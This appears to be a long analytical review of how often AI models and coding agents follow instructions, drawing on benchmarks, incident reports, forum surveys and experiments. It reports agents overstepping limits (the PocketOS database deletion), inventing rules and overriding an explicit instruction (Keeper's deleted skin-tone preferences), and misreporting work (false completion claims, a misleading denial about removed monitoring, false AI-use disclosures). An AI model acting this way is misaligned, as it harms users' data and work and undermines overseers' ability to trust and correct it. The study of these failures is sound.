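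Whole-prompt rates from different benchmarks are not comparable either. Claude Opus 4.5 passed a far larger share of individual checks on OctoBench than o1-mini did on AGENTIF, but its share of flawless tasks was barely higher than o1-mini's share of flawless prompts, because each OctoBench task has nearly three times as many checks as an AGENTIF prompt.

AGENTIF is more useful for comparing kinds of constraint. o1-mini met 59.8% of plainly stated constraints but only 37.5% of those with a condition, such as including a keyword only if the output exceeds 100 words. When Qi and colleagues took conditional constraints that four models had failed and restated them without the condition, the models succeeded in more than 30% of cases. In those cases, the model could do what the constraint required but had misjudged whether it applied. o1-mini also met only 43.2% of constraints on tool use. When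 a prompt exceeded 6,000 words, almost no model met every constraint in it.

People reviewed the constraints and scoring methods, but GPT-4o, one of the models tested, did much of the drafting and judging. One author works at Zhipu AI, whose GLM-Z1-32B was also tested. Neither model came first on either measure.

### Prompts and ratings from people

Real requests are rarely as tidy as IFEval's. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which people wrote all 1,645 prompts and the criteria for judging the answers. Most of the paper's authors work at Meta, which develops its own models, and Surge AI supplied the prompts and criteria. In an example from Surge AI, a user plans a weekend in Florida over four messages, moving a dinner reservation and adding a massage. Finally, the user asks to be back at the hotel by 8pm. The hotel is 40 minutes from downtown, so the model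 has to work out that the group must leave by 7:20.

OpenAI's o3-mini judged each criterion separately, and an answer passed only if it met them all. These are the results for three models with extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | One complex prompt | Instructions from earlier messages | Instructions in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
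| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% |

Instructions seem to be harder to follow when they are spread over a conversation. Scores in the middle column are well below those for single prompts, even though the average there is only 6.1 criteria, against 7.4 for single prompts. The system-prompt column comes closest to the standing rules of a coding project, but its conversations average 9.8 criteria, so its scores would be lower than those for single prompts even if each criterion were equally easy.

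The absolute rates are less informative about everyday use, because the writers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed. The judge may also be wrong fairly often. Surge AI reports that a judge Meta trained for the purpose reached an F1 score of 0.728 against human judgments (1 would be perfect agreement), and that this was 41% better than just prompting a language model. The published results come from just prompting o3-mini, which may have done better or worse than the prompted model in that comparison.

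Deccan AI's *IF Benchmark* relies on human raters instead. Three people rated each answer to 278 prompts, and the majority decided. Deccan AI sells evaluation and training data to AI developers, so it benefits from the conclusion that standard benchmarks miss important failures. It compared GPT-5.2 High with Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 received full marks for following constraints on 70.9% of prompts, against 59.4% for Gemini. The failure rates for particular constraints give a less consistent picture:

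| Constraint | GPT-5.2 High failed | Gemini 3 Pro failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 40% | 28% |
| Number of words | 18.8% | 27.4% |
| Forbidden words | 14.6% | 25% |
| Required words | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| Table format | 42.6% | 10.6% |

On this evidence, Gemini 3 Pro is the better choice for someone whose software reads tables, and GPT-5.2 for someone with a list of banned words. The overall winner depends on how many prompts of each kind the designers included. With only 278 prompts, some of these rates must rest on small samples, so the narrow gap on required words could easily be chance.

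Deccan AI also included prompts that contradict themselves and gave full marks to a model that pointed out the contradiction. GPT-5.2 passed 70.5% of these and Gemini passed 44.8%, because Gemini more often tried to satisfy both requirements without mentioning the conflict. IFEval can't give credit for pointing out a contradiction. For prompts whose requirements are difficult but possible to satisfy together, Deccan AI gives Gemini's pass rate as 78.6% in one place and 67.3% in another, so the comparison on those prompts is unusable.

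### Violations without a denominator

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 models and variants on tasks closer to office work than to writing exercises. All three authors work at Yellow.ai, which sells AI agents for customer service. Each model played one of five support agents and answered 600 customer queries from retrieved documents. The IT support agent, for example, had to acknowledge the user's problem with empathy, keep to four sentences and 100 words, and finish with a follow-up question.

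GPT-5 had the fewest violations, 660, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, 1,330. The best model therefore averaged 1.1 violations per answer, but the paper doesn't report how many rules applied, so the share GPT-5 followed is unknown. That share would be 89% if ten rules applied to each answer and 94.5% if twenty did. The total also doesn't show whether nearly every answer had one violation or a minority had many.

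The choice of judge and its instructions also make the count uncertain. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which itself took part and came third. It was told to look for implicit rules as well as explicit ones, so it had some freedom to decide what the rules were.

The prompts also conflict on how to decline a question. The IT agent's rules require the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that." to questions outside its field, but a general prompt shared by all agents requires "I am sorry I cannot answer your query with my current capability." A model that received such a question had to break one of the two rules. If the judge was given only the agent's own rules, it would have marked a model that used the shared wording as failing to follow instructions.

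The comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested under the same conditions. GPT-4.1 and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini gave correct answers 87% and 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini committed 1,077 violations, compared with 782 for GPT-4.1.

### From short prompts to long sessions

The newest proprietary models in these results are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may well do better on the same tests, given how quickly IFEval scores rose after 2023. But even a perfect IFEval score would not show whether a model follows a rule such as "never commit without asking". IFEval tests constraints that always apply, using short prompts that the model answers at once. An agent given the commit rule in an instruction file has to recognise when it applies, after dozens of other steps.

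The harder benchmarks give some reason to expect lower compliance under those conditions. Models did worse in AdvancedIF when instructions came from earlier in a conversation, and worse in AGENTIF when constraints were conditional or prompts were very long. These benchmarks still test single answers, so they can't show how often a model follows instructions during a working session. Tests of agents in code repositories come closer to measuring that.

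IFEval scores aren't an upper limit on real performance either. Almost nobody needs a research proposal without the letter "c", and writing one is harder than following most project rules. A model may indent code by two spaces without being told to, so compliance with that rule could be higher than on any of these benchmarks.

When a program can check a constraint, it can also reject a bad answer and ask for a new one. Dong and colleagues gave the small Qwen3-4B three attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt succeeded. Scored this way, it beat Llama-3.3-70B's single-attempt score. A company that needs valid JSON can retry in the same way and may never notice the model's failures. Retrying doesn't help once a coding agent has pushed a commit or deleted a file, and none of these benchmarks measures how often that happens.

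## What practitioners report: threads, incidents and surveys

People who use coding agents report on real projects, long sessions and irreversible actions, which benchmarks leave out. Most reports are short, angry forum posts, but a few give the rule, what the agent did and enough of a record for an outsider to judge whether the rule forbade it.

### Three documented cases

Tech Trenches describes a CLAUDE.md file with three rules about types: write everything in TypeScript, never use `any` (a type that switches off type checking), and prefer static types to guessing at runtime. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a type error between three service files, it added a runtime cast at the point of the call, which removed the error without correcting the types. According to the writer, the right fix was to make the types in the files match, which would have taken a minute. The same day, the agent ignored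 a written specification that called for one extra field in a server response, and built a workaround that made an additional request after every chat message. The writer went back to Opus 4.5.

This is fairly good evidence that the agent broke a clear rule, but much weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 follows instructions more reliably. People tend to switch after an unusually bad day, and the next days will probably be better whichever model they switch to. Claude Code also ran Opus 4.6 at a lower default reasoning effort between 4 March and 7 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Anyone who switched models in those weeks may have changed the reasoning effort too.

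The best-known case involves PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the infrastructure provider Railway. According to Crane's explanation, relayed in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token that was more powerful than PocketOS had realised. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption. According to Verdict, PocketOS had its database back after a couple of days.

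It is less clear which instruction the agent broke. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, writes that it acted "despite explicit instructions prohibiting destructive actions". gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) discusses a rule that the agent quoted afterwards, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Crane describes that wording as consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt, so the rule probably came from Cursor rather than PocketOS.

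Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, because deleting a Railway volume isn't a command in git, a version-control program. Most people would still have understood the rule's purpose. If PocketOS's own instruction file prohibited destructive actions in general, the deletion clearly violated it. If only the git rule applied, the deletion was closer to the overreach that Qu and colleagues tested. The description of the agent's deletion of the database in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still includes the word "reportedly".

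The matchmaking company Keeper has published a more detailed record. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out Keeper's timeline. An engineer compiled it from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history. On 15 October 2026 an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had listed, including skin tone. Five days later, Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep them all unless one hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within 90 minutes, one of its helper agents had shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another had added skin tone.

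On 22 October Claude wrote to the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, its review agent wrote that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Keeper says about 6.5% of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

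Keeper released four redacted exhibits with the timeline, and Gemini 4 Neon, a Google model that competes with Claude, wrote the summary. Keeper's founder, Jake Kozloski, had earlier asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. The same filter also discarded preferences for features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, which looks more like carelessness than ideology. Whatever the motive, if the dated entries are genuine, Claude accepted a clear instruction and delivered code that did the opposite. The helper agents may never have received the lead's instruction, in which case the failure was in how the work was passed down.

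A single well-documented case is enough to prove that agents sometimes break clear instructions, and the Keeper case involved a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. Collecting more such cases would not show how often this happens, because nobody counted how often the same agents complied. The Tech Trenches author, who has supervised thousands of sessions, still catches violations "weekly" after three AI reviewers have checked the work. One violation a week would be 10% of sessions for someone who runs ten a week and 1% for someone who runs a hundred.

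### What a model's confession can show

In both Opus 4.6 cases, the model admitted breaking its rules. When asked about the cast, it quoted all three typing rules and acknowledged a "direct violation of instructions". Crane says his agent listed the safety rules it had broken. gu-log infers that the rules "went in, and were understood".

A verbatim quotation shows that the model had the rule's text when it answered, but not necessarily when it acted, since an agent can open the instruction file to write its reply.

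The confession is poor evidence of why the model broke the rule. A model produces an explanation as it produces any other text, by computing what is likely to come next, and by then its context contains the rule, the damage and the user's angry response. Its record of its reasons is mainly the reasoning it wrote at the time, which can be missing. From 26 March to 10 April 2026, the Claude Code bug that affected resumed sessions kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude continued working, in Anthropic's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". If a user asked for its reasons in such a session, Claude may have reconstructed them from what remained in its context.

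RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports a similar objection from Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd. He argues that questioning a model after a failed session proves nothing, because it almost always apologises, even if its decision was correct. If he is right, a confession is about as likely when the stated cause is false as when it is true, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind about the cause. In one GitHub issue that Tech Trenches cites, Claude explained that its "default mode always wins because it requires less cognitive effort". A model trained on human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it described anything inside the model.

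Muller describes an incident at OpenAI in October 2026 in which a coding agent delegated a software migration to a subagent and told it to preserve monitoring "as appropriate". The subagent took this as permission to remove the monitoring. When questioned, the first agent denied having removed it, which was literally true but didn't help anyone trying to find out what had happened.

Crane's post started an argument on the FreeBSD forums, in the thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about whether a language model can confess. One participant suggested putting fake production data in a sandbox to see whether an agent deletes it. Repeating that test enough times would also show how often the agent does so.

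### Impressions and surveys

Reports of good compliance often appear in complaints. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says that Codex had followed instructions and made small, targeted changes until a few days earlier. A post on DEV Community, *Claude Code Quality Drops Post-4.6, Users Report 25% Task Failure Rate*, relays one Hacker News user's view that Claude Code misses about 25% of instructions, while Codex is 95% reliable. The headline wrongly attributes the 25% figure to multiple users and presents it as a rate of failed tasks rather than missed instructions.

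The estimate that Cursor rules work 20 to 25% of the time is also one person's impression, and it could be sincere but far from the rate at which the agent follows each rule. People notice when an agent breaks a rule but usually not when it follows one. If an agent follows 95% of applicable rules, and its user remembers every breach but only one in sixty of the times it complied, the user will remember the rules as working 24% of the time. The developer may also have meant that 20 to 25% of sessions had no violations. With 20 applicable rules per session and independent breaches, a per-rule rate of 93% would produce that result.

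Practitioners can also overestimate how much the tools help. Tech Trenches cites a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues. They were 19% slower with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

Well-known programmers disagree just as sharply about coding agents in general. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* reports that Hotz reached that verdict after six months of testing. It contrasts him with Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic and says that people who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive. Both discussed productivity and code quality, and neither gave a figure for how often agents break instructions.

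Surveys of developers mostly measure trust. In Stack Overflow's 2026 Developer Survey, as reported by Muller, nearly half of respondents said they trust AI output when they can verify it, and 6.6% said they would trust it for important decisions. Tech Trenches cites a survey by Qodo, a company that sells code-review tools, in which 88% of developers had low confidence in shipping AI code without review. These figures don't measure how often AI breaks rules, since a developer can distrust code that follows every project rule but might contain a bug, or trust an agent that regularly ignores a rule about comments.

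### Who writes a post

Forums also overrepresent people with something to complain about. Let *v* be the share of users who have met a violation, and suppose that they are *r* times as likely to post as everyone else. If each person who posts does so once, and everyone who has met a violation mentions it, the share of posts that report one is

*rv* / (*rv* + 1 − *v*).

If 10% of users have seen a violation and they are ten times as likely to post as other users, then 1 / (1 + 0.9), or 53%, of the people posting would be complaining about something that 90% of users had never seen.

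The calculation can also run backwards. If 53% of posts report a violation, the share of users who have met one depends entirely on *r*:

| Users who met a violation are this much likelier to post | Share of users who met one |
|---|---|
| equally likely | 53% |
| 3 times | 27% |
| 10 times | 10% |
| 100 times | 1.1% |

Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it probably jumps when a complaint goes viral. In late November 2026, after several developers had accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning work, others began looking for it too. One of them, the pixel artist Astropulse, had used Claude to help build an image model. He posted images showing that it still produced broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while a model built with Gemini produced clean ones after 4,000. He also said that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, but the images show only that the model built with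 Gemini worked better. Kozloski announced his audit the next morning.

Selection can also hide violations, because people only post about the ones they notice. According to Keeper's timeline, the preferences had been gone for about five weeks before Kozloski made the problem public.

### How users' complaints divide

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified many such complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. The researchers, at Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded general grumbling, service outages and tasks the agent couldn't do.

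They read posts to draw up categories, used a language model to search for missing ones, and ended with 23. GPT-5.1 then sorted the whole collection and found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, or 2.7% of the total. Those posts contained 6,623 separate failures. These are some of the categories:

| What the user complained about | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| The agent ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
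| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| It departed from the agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| It misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| It did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| It used sub-agents beyond what the user had authorised | 0.6% |

The 13.0% is a share of reported failures, not of instructions given. It is also a narrow count, and adding departures from the expected course, work outside the task and consequential steps taken without asking brings the total to 36%. The complaint in issue 27032 would probably fall under the last row, although the user had an explicit rule against what the agent did.

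Two of the researchers checked the classifier against their own reading of 95 posts. About 95% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it missed roughly a third of the labels the researchers had assigned. The true share could be higher, because only 25 of the posts were chosen at random. The classifier had already found a failure in the other 70, so the check could reveal little about posts where it had wrongly found none.

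The group of complaints that includes ignored instructions and departures from plans fell from 31.4% of reported failures to 20.7% over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, so users now give them bigger tasks and run into other problems. That is plausible, but the share would have fallen by the same amount if the number of these complaints had stayed constant while all the others rose by about three-quarters.

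In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. They first asked each participant to describe a failure from memory, and only 36 could recall a specific one. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology from memory, but 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it recognised it from experience.

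The survey also gives a direct check on the forum counts. The researchers ranked the 23 categories by how often Reddit users reported them and by how many participants had experienced them, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey could have missed a moderate relationship. For example, 5 of 17 participants had seen an agent bypass a security control, which is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 56% among such users. Even so, Mittal and colleagues conclude that Reddit is useful for finding out which failures exist but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

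Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaint threads probably underrepresent those failures. The long-term remedy participants proposed most often was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of proposed measures. Some future complaints about broken rules will presumably concern rules that users wrote in response to earlier failures.

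### Complaints that developers confirmed

Selection makes the number of complaints a bad measure of how common a problem is, but complaints can still be accurate, even when the developer's own tests find nothing. In August 2025 users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) eventually traced the reports to three infrastructure bugs. The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

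One of the bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Users who said Claude had deteriorated and users who had noticed nothing could both have been describing their own experience accurately.

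OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that autumn and found some smaller faults but no single large one, according to the Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell when the harness condensed a long conversation several times. Before the investigation, OpenAI's usage and main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of trouble.

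Claude Code's users were right again in spring 2026, though some of their complaints were too vague to test. One user quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* called Claude Code "so superficial and stupid I can't trust anything it does anymore". At first, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. It then found three causes: the lower reasoning effort, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. On one evaluation, that line lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by 3%. Willison concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though the models were not to blame.

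Developers haven't confirmed every wave of complaints. When users said in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse, OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

The faults that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed affected general quality rather than instruction-following specifically. Some could have looked like failures to follow instructions, since an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may well abandon an agreed plan. The length limit did harm because Claude followed it. These post-mortems therefore support the users' claim that something had gone wrong, but they don't show that the models had become less likely to follow instructions.

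Anthropic came closer to confirming a failure to follow instructions in November 2026, when it responded to the accusations of sabotage. Edwin Arbus, of its communications team, denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. But RBC-Ukraine reports that he acknowledged a kind of excessive caution, in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made up during a long task. He said this happened with Opus 5.5 and in Anthropic's own work. Keeper's logs appear to contain an example. On 20 November, a month after a helper agent first set skin tone aside, a different agent starting a new task noted that "skin tone is protected".

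## Experiments on how often coding agents keep project rules

Complaints record when agents broke rules but rarely when they followed them. In an experiment, researchers choose the rules and the tasks, so they can count how often agents follow or break the rules and calculate a rate. That rate applies to the rules they chose, which may not resemble the ones programmers write.

### What instruction files contain

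*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* is an October 2026 census of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects. About a quarter (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in their main directory, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among projects with these files, the median length of the instructions was 818 words, and one project in ten had more than 3,010. Language models split the files into 341,852 statements, about 57 per project. In an average project, slightly more than half of the statements were rules, which suggests about 30 rules per project, though far fewer will apply to any one task.

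Most of the rules were routine. About three-quarters of the projects had rules about code conventions, and nearly as many had rules about building the software. Half required the agent to check its work before reporting it done. Most projects prohibited something, but prohibitions made up only about 16% of the directives in an average file. Only 3.5% of directives were vague, so vague wording probably doesn't explain most broken rules.

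The figures for topics are rough. The census's author classified 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on the topic of only 43 to 50% of them. He and the models agreed on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82 to 83% of cases.

### Working patches that break project rules

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the rules that twelve open-source Python projects set for contributors. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 separate requirements from the projects' documentation. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory, concerned the contributor's own work and could be checked by a program. They call the resulting benchmark SWE-CC.

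Opus 5 also wrote a checking program for each rule. SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the program for that rule finds every commit the agent made and measures the first line of its message. If the agent made no commit, the rule was never triggered and is counted as neither kept nor broken. If a rule was triggered but the record of the run lacks the evidence to check it, the program gives no verdict.

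Most of these rules were written for people, and only four of the twelve projects publish a file addressed to coding agents. The rules are specific to each project, so an agent can't guess them all from general good practice. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one.

In each of the 500 tasks, the agent had to fix a bug, commit the change and write the description submitted with it for review. Dang and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In one setting, the agent's prompt included a link to the project's documentation and an instruction to read it first; in the other, the agent found the rules in a local file.

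With only the link, the agents produced working patches in 74.6 to 94.4% of runs, depending on the model and harness, but kept only 51.8 to 63.8% of the applicable rules. One patch to Django passed every test but used `assertTrue` where the project's guidelines require `assertIs`. In runs that fixed the bug, an average of 22.6 rules applied, and the agent broke 7.7 of them. Supplying the rules in a file reduced the average number broken to 6.6. About half of the violations, such as committing without running the tests, were visible only in the record of the agent's work, not in the finished patch.

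Breaking 7.7 rules out of 22.6 is a violation rate of 34.1%, which seems to imply that agents kept 65.9%, more than any of them did. The two figures have different denominators. Dang and colleagues calculate the share kept from the rules that received a verdict, but the 22.6 also includes rules that didn't. Pooling their results for each kind of rule gives roughly this breakdown of 100 triggered rules in the setting with the link:

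| Outcome | Rules |
|---|---|
| Kept | 47 |
| Broken | 36 |
| No verdict | 17 |

The agents therefore broke about 43% of the rules that received a verdict (36 of 83) but 36% of the rules that were triggered. The remaining difference between 36% and 34.1% is probably because the 34.1% figure covers only runs that fixed the bug.

Rules about contributions made with AI, such as a duty to disclose which tools the contributor used, account for about 39% of all the violations in the setting with the link. Only 37 of the 823 rules are of this kind, but most of them applied in nearly every run. Without them, the agents kept about 67% of the rules that received a verdict, rather than 57%.

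Some of those failures were unavoidable. Eighteen checks, most of them from AI policies, require something from a person, such as a statement that a human has read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully provide that, and these checks have no passing case. Dang and colleagues scored them like the others.

The effect of supplying the rules also depended on their kind. These are the results in OpenHands for five of the eight kinds:

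| Kind of rule | Kept with a link to the documentation | Kept with the rules in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Descriptions and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Models already write code in the usual style, so reading the style rules changed little. Compliance with commit message conventions, which are more arbitrary, rose by 27 percentage points.

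The checking programs probably overstate violations somewhat. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of them, and their verdicts imply that about 87% of the full set encode their rules correctly. When the two disagreed, it was usually over whether a program applied its rule too widely, which can make compliant work look like a violation. Dang and colleagues left the faulty programs in, and they label 529 of the 823 programs as approximate. One of these, for example, detects the past tense by looking for verbs ending in "-ed" and a list of irregular forms. Using only the exact checks changed no model's score by more than 4.7 points, so the approximations can't explain most of the shortfall.

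An agent can also improve its score by doing less. In one example, a one-line commit triggered six rules and followed all of them, while a fuller submission triggered 24 and followed 23. The fuller submission scored lower, though it would be more useful to most projects.

### Rules that agents never read

In the setting with the link, the prompt included the instruction "Fetch and read those guidelines before you start any work". This instruction was clear and applied in every run, but agents tried to fetch the guidelines in only 28.9% of runs. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of its runs in OpenHands, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6% of its runs in each harness.

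This report counts each run in which the agent didn't try to read the rules as a violation, though Dang and colleagues treat it as a failure to find them. Some attempts also failed, partly because the harness cut off long output, and the model received at least some policy text in only 12.6% of all runs. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

The 51.8 to 63.8% therefore mostly measures how often an agent's ordinary habits happened to match a project's rules, rather than how often it followed instructions. An agent can keep a rule by accident without ever having seen it.

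Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents look for rules when nobody tells them to. They chose 106 issues from 49 open-source repositories with written rules about AI contributions. Each issue tested one of four requirements:

- Refuse to contribute, because the project doesn't accept work by AI.
- Disclose that an AI did the work.
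- Run the checks that the project requires.
- Leave a particular step to a person.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.5, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They opened the file containing the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. This count leaves out cases where the harness had already loaded the rule through AGENTS.md. In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent never opened the file.

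Those 242 cases show that agents don't look for project policies, but not that they disregard rules they have read. A human newcomer who submits a patch without checking the contribution guidelines makes the same mistake. For programmers, this means that a rule in a separate policy document has little or no effect on an agent unless the harness loads it.

### Rules that were in context and still broken

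In another condition, Yang and colleagues copied the relevant rule word for word into AGENTS.md, which every harness in the study loaded. This is closer to the complaint that an agent ignored a rule in its instruction file. The table shows how often each agent complied before and after the rule was added:

| Requirement | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
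| Refuse to contribute | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Disclose AI use | 23% → 20% | 17% → 60% | 40% → 77% | 37% → 77% |
| Run the required checks | 54% → 46% | 4% → 8% | 92% → 92% | 42% → 42% |

Each figure is based on 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of a few points is not meaningful. No agent met the fourth requirement, to leave a step to a person, in its 9 or 10 runs without the quotation, and the study gives no usable estimate for runs with the quotation.

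Quoting the rule greatly improved disclosure for three of the four agents, but it made no clear difference to whether agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 ran them in 23 of 25 runs both with and without the rule, so its high score reflects its default behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed this requirement in more than half its runs with the rule in context, even though the rule was clear and running checks did not conflict with the user's request. This is good evidence for the practitioners' complaint, at least for that model.

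Yang and colleagues say in their introduction that a general reminder, the quoted rule and later feedback each raised disclosure to at least 77% and verification to at least 90%. Their detailed results support this only for feedback, and even with feedback GPT-5.3-Codex reached just 55% on disclosure. Some agents also made false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, which counted as a violation, and in other runs an agent ticked a box stating that no AI had been used.

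The failures to refuse are harder to interpret. The user had asked the agent to fix an issue in a project that banned AI contributions, so the agent could obey the rule only by declining the request. Models usually favour a user's request over project documents that contradict it. The agent also submitted nothing to the project. It left commits and a description in a sandbox, and the researchers treated those as a submission. A user might reasonably want a fix for private use even when the project bans AI contributions.

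Yang and colleagues then sent each non-compliant agent a message naming the clause it had broken. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30. Keeping the contribution may not have been disobedience, even though the latest message now supported the ban. The researchers describe that message in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw, and an agent told to "fix" its work might reasonably edit it instead of discarding it.

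A model judge decided many of these cases and had to cite evidence from the run. Two of the researchers labelled a sample to calibrate the judge, and a later human audit found no errors. Uncertain verdicts counted as non-compliance, so the true compliance rates may be a little higher.

### When two rules conflict

If two rules conflict, the measured compliance rate depends on which one the researcher counts. Dhuri (2026) ran into this problem in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. He gave four coding agents small web applications to extend in three steps, with either no instruction file, a 278-word file of rules, or a neutral file of about the same length. He archived his predictions and analysis code before the run, and scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see.

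One rule required an idempotency key for any operation that another program might repeat, for example because it didn't receive a reply. The key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid, say, charging a customer twice. The rule listed payment calls as one example. Another rule required agents to implement exactly what each task specified, and some tasks involved repeatable operations but didn't call for a key.

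Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, required the key anyway in six of its twelve projects. The hidden tests never supplied a key, and Codex's average pass rate was 67.7%, compared with 99.0% without a file and 100% with the neutral file. Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

The file supports both readings. A third rule required agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, which favours Codex CLI. But it also limited them to readings "consistent with the task" and barred them from inventing scope, which favours the other three agents. On balance, Codex CLI probably applied the rule too broadly, because the four projects where it did worst were not payment projects. One of the other two was a payment project, though, and requiring a key there is much easier to defend.

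Dhuri's hidden tests follow the task as he understood it, so Codex CLI appears to have failed. A SWE-CC-style check of the idempotency rule might have passed Codex CLI and failed the other three agents on the same code. So the scores don't show which agent followed its instructions. The person who wrote the file is at least partly responsible for the conflict, but an agent that noticed it could have asked for a decision. Codex CLI didn't do so in any of the 108 steps it took across the three conditions.

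In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed most of the hidden tests. The tests Codex had written itself did pass. Its first message in each affected project mentioned the new requirement, so a careful user could have caught the problem.

The rest of the file, which covered sound practices such as exact arithmetic for money and safe database queries, had no measurable effect. The agents wrote no bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for, with or without those instructions. His automatic checkers flagged 31 lines, but when he read them, all were false alarms. This is a reason for some caution about SWE-CC, because its reviewers mainly examined the checking programs, not the violations those programs reported.

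Dhuri worked alone, writing the rules, the applications and the tests and scoring the agents' messages. He ran each combination of agent, project and file only once, and Codex CLI might interpret the rule differently in another run. The 11 misleading reports came from only four projects, because later steps built on the first. Dhuri also tested whether agents would take forbidden actions, but an error in his run script kept him from finding out whether the file made a difference.

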